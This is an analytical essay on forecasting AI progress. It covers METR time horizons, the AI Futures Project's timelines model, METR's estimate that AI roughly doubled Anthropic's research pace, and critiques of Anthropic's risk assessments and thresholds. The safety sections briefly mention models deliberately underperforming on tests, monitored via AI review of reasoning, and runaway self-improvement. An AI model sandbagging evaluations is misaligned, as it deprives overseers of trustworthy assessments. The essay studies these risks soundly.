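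The two verdicts differ largely because the scorers counted different predictions. A website that collects the most attention-grabbing predictions will find mostly bold ones, and when these fail, they usually come true late or not at all. Todd started from survey medians and his own past forecasts, which tend to be cautious. Some of his examples also have the same flaw as the AI Impacts milestones. The panel's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the score reached 94% in September 2026. That forecast can already be counted as too slow, but 2030 forecasts that turn out to be too fast can't appear on the list yet.

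Even so, among benchmark forecasts whose dates have passed, most of the large misses on technical ability underestimated progress, and the exceptions, such as SWE-bench Verified, were small. This bias doesn't extend to technology in general. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

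AI revenue and the use of AI at work have both exceeded forecasts. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work hours by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. So even if people underestimate what AI can do, they don't always overestimate how quickly the world will use it. They may do so mainly for uses that need vehicles, factories or permits, rather than only an internet connection. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because driverless cars have to win approval city by city. Driverless cars will soon provide a test. The median expert expects them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, but doubling every year from 0.27% would bring them to only 2.2%.

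Anyone correcting an expert forecast of AI ability should probably adjust it towards faster progress, but there is no reliable figure for how far. This tendency to underestimate progress could also disappear, because forecasters notice their mistakes, as Steinhardt did, and those who recently predicted too little progress may overcorrect.

### Experts, generalists and simple extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts did better on the AI questions, though their advantage may be due to a single surprise. By 2026 the two groups' outlooks differed little, and superforecasters expected some milestones slightly earlier than experts did. General forecasting skill seems to partly substitute for knowledge of AI, and to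 do so better once progress is obvious.

Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This fits the research that Kahneman and Klein cite on mechanical prediction. But the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

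Metaculus forecasters have done somewhat better against a simple formula. Alexander reports an analysis that compared forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with a formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by an average of 1.25 points across all the questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Either AI is harder to forecast than most topics, or the site asks harder questions about it.

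Forecasts made by extrapolation also depend on the method used. The best FrontierMath score was about 24% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later. Adding the same gain again gives a forecast of 57% for the end of 2026, multiplying by the same ratio gives 69%, and extrapolating the odds of solving a problem, which keeps the score below 100%, gives 60%. The score had passed all three by September of that year. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, but human forecasters did no better. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel, and models passed that figure within months.

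AI systems may soon make better forecasts than any of these groups. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to unusual ones.

All these comparisons rest on very few independent events. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and FrontierMath in both the AI Digest survey and the monthly panel. Progress on different benchmarks also tends to come from the same new models. Dozens of resolved questions might therefore amount to only three or four separate surprises since 2021. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time would still have a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right, so a record this short can't distinguish good calibration from bad.

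Scored forecasts do little to settle the long-range questions on which experts disagree most. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

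## Trend models and measurements of acceleration

Forecasters who distrust opinion can measure some aspect of AI, see how fast it is growing and extrapolate the trend. They still have to choose what to measure and which curve to fit, but other people can check those choices. Many such forecasts start from METR's time horizons. Since November 2026, some have also used METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

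### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR hires professionals to do them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates or test runs where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check any that look like cheating.

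Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to this decline, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours for 50% reliability and 3.1 hours for 80%, which makes *k* about 0.84. The same curve gives the model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 24% chance of completing a 64-hour task.

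A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The success rate is an average, so it can differ from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the work, so someone who knows a project well might finish much sooner. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

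The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

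Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR (2026) introduced a new task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not be an equally hard step for AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

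### When models outrun the tasks

To locate the 50% point accurately, METR needs many tasks that a model fails about half the time. Once a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long people need to complete them.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

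METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

This uncertainty carries over into forecasts. Suppose we want to know when AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

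months to wait = doubling time × log₂(167/*h*)

METR's original estimate of the doubling time was about seven months, and more recent estimates are around four. The number of months, counted from March 2026, is then:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 14 | 24 |
| 55 hours | 6 | 11 |

The answer could be as early as September 2026 or as late as September 2028. Both extremes are unlikely, because each combines two unlikely values. But the table assumes a constant doubling time, so the true uncertainty could be wider.

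METR published new estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out six months after METR tested Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours, a four-month doubling time predicts 45 hours by then, and a seven-month doubling time predicts 29. A working week of 40 hours is closer to the faster trend, but it doesn't rule out the slower one because the errors are large and the tasks changed. If the new figures are right, the horizon will reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027.

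The new tests also include work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating the time-horizon trend therefore gives little indication of when AI will be able to choose a good research question.

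### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project tries to forecast what happens when AI speeds up the research that improves it. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. In December 2025 it published a mathematical model, which works roughly as follows:

1. It estimates how fast a company's "effective compute" is growing. This is the computing power used in training, multiplied by improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms.
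2. It estimates how much effective compute would produce an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
3. It estimates how much AI speeds up research before that point, and adds the resulting progress to the growth in step 1.
4. It continues to later milestones, using estimates of how quickly AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments.
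5. It repeats the calculation with many plausible combinations of inputs, which gives a range of dates.

The authors then adjust the dates for things they think the model omits. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the authors, have moved their medians considerably:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
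| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. This is a harder milestone, so the last revision is larger than it looks. *AI 2027* is not in the table because it described one possible path rather than a median, but the December 2025 forecasts were clearly later than its dates.

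Much of the April revision came from new inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The doubling time came from measurements, but nobody has measured how long a horizon is required.

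For this reason the authors looked for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. They prefer uplift, and they offer a simple version that anyone can calculate. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

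months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, the uplift needed for the Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. On those figures, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, in May 2028. If uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, the wait falls to 13 months. If it was only 1.2, near the top of the range in METR's second trial with programmers, the wait is 33 months.

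All three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement was weaker evidence of robust forecasts than it seemed, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and fed the results into the same model. The authors found the agreement somewhat encouraging, and a new measurement surprised them three months later.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

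The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before then.

| Analysis | Growth rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
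| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

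The 95% interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analysing the data. Other ways of analysing it widen the range considerably, with almost no acceleration at the low end. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

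METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

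Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made the same leap as OpenAI a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread to which its pseudonymous author added a comment after METR's report, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that year, and AI agents were then too weak to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. A later leap by Anthropic would also help to explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes every developer.

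The data fit several other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when Mythos Preview appeared. The growth rate after the jump was 1.63 or 1.69 times the earlier one, depending on when the new trend began. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report named hiring as the most important factor in the acceleration or one of the top two.

METR had more evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this material to tell whether the acceleration came from AI speeding up research or from a late leap in training methods.

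Readers can therefore partly check the estimate of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust. Hardwig's physicists were in a similar position, and METR is a much better source to trust than a company with shares to sell. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. METR also depends on companies for future access, and says that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

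METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. This is close to AI's share of a doubling if AI accounts for 80% of it on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8, or 1.74). The *AI 2027* scenario reached that pace five months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

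Events with a 4% chance do happen, but we should also become more suspicious of the model. Suppose we had been 80% confident that it was sound, and thought that if it was not, an acceleration this large had a 30% chance. Our confidence in the model should then fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

This assumes the 1.7 is correct. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, which would put AI's share at only about 1.2. Part of the model's apparent failure could be measurement error.

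If the model did fail, the cause might be its inputs, such as the current uplift or its doubling time. Forecasters can correct these with better data. The cause might instead be its structure, meaning the form of the trend and how one quantity affects another. If the structure is wrong, a forecast that covers every plausible input can still miss the actual outcome.

Past data often can't tell us which structure is right. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours and doubles in four months. On one view, every later doubling also takes four months. On another, each takes 10% less time than the one before. After three doublings the second trend is only about five weeks ahead, which is far too little for METR's tests to detect. But after 40 months the first has reached about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, while the second has become infinite:

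4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Nobody knows what an infinite horizon would mean in practice, but a forecaster who assumes the second trend will expect AI to complete tasks of any length within four years.

Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprise partly by filtering the old model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. Filtering is a reasonable way to correct the inputs, but it does not change the model's structure, and it relies on a small minority of the simulations that made the model look plausible in August.

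They compared this with simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. None of these depends on the full model, though most use data from one company over about a year. They looked for the error in their August model but reached no firm conclusion. They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

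The episode is some evidence in favour of developers' judgement. In April the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did, but gave this little weight. By November its view had moved much closer to theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and argues that outsiders should have listened to insiders who were already saying that progress was much faster. But METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's own index and interviewed Anthropic's staff, so this was not a fully independent test of the staff's beliefs.

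### The case for further acceleration

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that. She did not work on METR's report or see the hidden evidence, but her argument relies only on the headline result.

AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the overall rate of progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, software's contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total, so software must improve three times as fast. To allow for other assumptions and for factors besides AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

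Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a common economic formula that treats labour and experiments as equally important,

pace of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour has to increase fourfold to double the pace of progress and ninefold to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while staff informally report about twelve times.

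Her estimate depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered half as much as experiments, the increase needed would be 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. The earlier estimates by Redwood Research and Anthropic also differ widely, at about 5 and 40. The staff's figure does not resolve this disagreement, because METR's 2025 trial showed that people can be poor at estimating their own uplift.

The more important claim is that the acceleration could compound, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. All three together determine whether progress keeps accelerating. For example, suppose a 10% improvement in AI provides 30% more labour, which adds only 15% to total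 effort because experiments also need computing power. If the extra effort improves AI by 12%, the next round will be bigger and progress will accelerate, but if it improves AI by only 7%, each round will be smaller than the last.

Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, and the second and third slightly stronger. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely but far from inevitable, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. Even without an explosion, he expects automating AI research to make progress much faster.

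### The case for a slowdown

Computing power may limit the gains. Davidson says METR's finding counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has yet tried, and AI researchers would need larger training runs to discover these, however much thinking they did.

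Some recent gains probably can't be repeated. The blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that time horizons have grown unusually fast because companies have been increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but it has not clearly slowed yet. dprkay thinks the share may now be too high to double again.

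The cost of running AI researchers could become a limit too. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published figures that spending on AI by its heavier users doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day each. At that rate, each would be spending more than $8 million a day within a year. OpenAI can't sustain that growth, even if its true costs are a tenth of its list prices. dprkay expects that using AI more efficiently would delay the limit by only a few months.

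Energy is a slower constraint. If each year a company quadruples its computing power and its chips do 40% more work for the same electricity, its demand for electricity almost triples annually. Starting from one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, it would need roughly 23 gigawatts after three years. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer than that to build. This is a strong reason to doubt that computing power can keep growing this fast, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, because AI researchers can still improve the software that runs on existing chips. The energy constraint may not bind soon. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, although Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific ones.

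Research judgement may be the hardest limit to get round. If AI does 80% of research work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

Faster AI could not raise the speedup above five while people still had to do 20% of the work. The useless evaluations in METR's November tests suggest that AI is still far from being able to do some of that work, and Pachocki's observation that training favours easily measured abilities is a reason to expect the gap to last. But the 20% could shrink. Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's test of next steps, and even a modest further gain in research taste would raise the limit. If people had to do only 10% of the work, research could become almost ten times faster.

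People who expected benchmark progress to slow have so far been wrong more often than right. That is a reason to doubt their forecasts for the next year, but each of these limits could take effect later, and several could do so together. The strongest reason to expect continued acceleration is METR's finding that AI contributed to it while computing power grew no faster than before, though this is also the finding that outsiders are least able to check.

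Future scores could help show whether the change in pace was a one-off or is compounding. On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. Over the next six months, it should rise by another 14 or 15 points if the change was a one-off, or by about 22 if the pace climbs steadily to double its current rate. That seven-point difference should be visible, since it equals about three months of progress at the current rate. But benchmarks that models have almost completed can hide an acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could make progress look like a single jump when Mythos appeared. To tell the difference, outsiders would need Anthropic to keep publishing the scores of models it has not released.

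## Safety assessments and their outside reviews

Anthropic plans to have stronger precautions in place by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research, so that pace matters for safety decisions as well as forecasts. Its staff have to judge whether a model has reached that point, and they make similar judgements about weapons and about models that might act against people's wishes. METR has checked several of these assessments, sometimes using evidence that the public can't see.

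### How a developer argues that a model is safe enough

The usual argument goes like this:

1. The developer describes a way in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the danger would become serious.
3. It tests the model. If the model falls well short of the threshold, the developer concludes that the risk is low.
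4. If the model might have reached the threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent harm, or that the model has no tendency to cause it.

An argument from inability is the easiest to check, since a model that can't do something won't do it, however badly it behaves. But it assumes the model tried its best in the tests. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to review the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

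Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, covering what the model can do and how it behaves. In 2026 it also began publishing Risk Reports, which cover all its models and the safeguards around them. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by a model and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

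Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that risk labels such as "very low" have a strict definition. Two experts could both call a risk "very low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. These labels also can't be given a Brier score, so a company could issue dozens of them without anyone learning how well calibrated its staff are.

### When the tests stop giving clear answers

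In 2025 Anthropic still felt able to use a test to rule out the need for stronger safeguards on one of its new models, Claude Sonnet 4. It gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside specialists graded the plans. People using the model scored 1.7 times as high as people who had only the internet, which was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times.

People using Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, scored 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio was about 2.5, which is also below the threshold. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could have been from 2 to 3 even if the 25% was exact. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the danger and gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards, using its judgement to be more cautious than its threshold required. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, and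 the February report gives the older model's result instead.

Tests of whether AI could automate research lost their value a little later. In 2025 GPT-5's short time horizon was still enough to show that it couldn't replace a research team. Anthropic similarly ruled that year that Opus 4 was below its threshold for autonomous work, and later showed METR (2025) the internal evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this kind of conclusion was not as straightforward for Opus 4.6 as it had been for earlier models. It had five pieces of evidence:

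| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| The hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in this |
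| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |

A score above 0.6 means the test can no longer rule out that a model is as good as an entry-level researcher, but it doesn't show that the model is that good. The person who designed the tests chose the 0.6 threshold by judgement. Once most of the tests could no longer rule out that level of ability, Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

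This problem extends beyond one company's tests. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure", even though METR had built a new set of much longer tasks.

### The survey behind "very low"

In May 2026 METR published its review of the automated-research part of the February report. It concluded that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of very low risk, and most of its objections concerned the survey.

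The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely". As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, those answers alone are compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%.

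Five of the 16 respondents did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But people may be less willing to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic singled out those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic did not recheck their answers, so its corrections could only make the result more reassuring.

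One of the five never directly answered the original question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it also wrote an updated review without this objection. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

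METR had several other objections:

- The survey's opening told staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher level of danger, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". This could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.
- METR's own trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.
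- Anthropic asked whether AI could fully automate research. Progress could become dangerously fast before that, for example if AI ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If Anthropic's original report had been its only evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

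Anthropic's judgement seems to have been right, but its published argument could have led to the same verdict about a more dangerous model. This matters because companies use similar arguments for successive models. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR finished it on 27 April, Anthropic already had the much more capable Mythos Preview.

### A factor of two

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used a new threshold for automated research. As Cotra describes it, a model meets this threshold if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power.

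The report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, including one known only as Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. According to a news story on the trading site Webull, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were reaching their limits. It rated the overall risk as low.

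Anthropic also had a newer test, which measures how often a model can find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Models still have some room to improve on this test, but the 85% is another expert judgement, since nobody has seen a model that can replace the staff.

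In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had far more access than in the spring, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

The two verdicts on the threshold are closer than they sound. "Not yet twice as fast" is literally true of METR's main estimate for the year to October, which was 1.9, but no existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. The wording of the threshold is also open to interpretation. If AI alone must double the pace, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's share falls short. If the overall pace must double, with AI as the main cause, the estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly at the threshold.

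Anthropic's own position was also changing. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thought it had already met.

METR and Anthropic could agree that the risk was low despite disagreeing about the threshold, because a doubling is meant only as a warning. Anthropic worries most about a runaway acceleration, in which effective computing power grows at least a thousandfold within a year, and a company can pass the threshold while still being far from that.

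Anthropic plans to have several precautions ready by the time the line is crossed, including much better security and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems. Mowshowitz thinks the company isn't close to completing them. METR published its verdict almost four months after the date it applied to. If the pace of progress had doubled, the company had made more than seven months of progress at the old pace before outsiders could read that the warning might have been due in July.

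Thresholds that a company sets in advance are supposed to prevent it from deciding under pressure that a worrying result is acceptable, but this works only if the thresholds do not change. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose changelog lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last took effect a week before the August report's assessment date. Mowshowitz does not much object to the new threshold for automated research, but he thinks the one for new biological weapons has become too narrow. He expects any frontier company to change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

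There is a good argument for letting companies make some changes to their thresholds, since they write them before they know what the next models will be like. As Mowshowitz says, rules that nobody could ever relax would have to be lax from the start. But each change makes the process depend more on expert judgement, which it was meant to limit. An outsider can't easily tell whether staff changed a threshold because they had learned something or because a model was about to cross it.

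### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and that an assessment passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. How much a pass should reassure anyone then depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models also pass:

| Share of dangerous models that pass | Dangerous models among those that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
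|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 865 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 of 905 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 95 of 950 | 10% |

In the last case the assessment is worthless, because dangerous models pass as often as safe ones and a pass doesn't change the chance that a model is dangerous. A company that used this assessment would see 95% of its models pass. If the assessment caught nine in ten dangerous models instead, the pass rate would be only slightly lower, at about 87%. The company can therefore learn little about how good an assessment is from a long list of passes.

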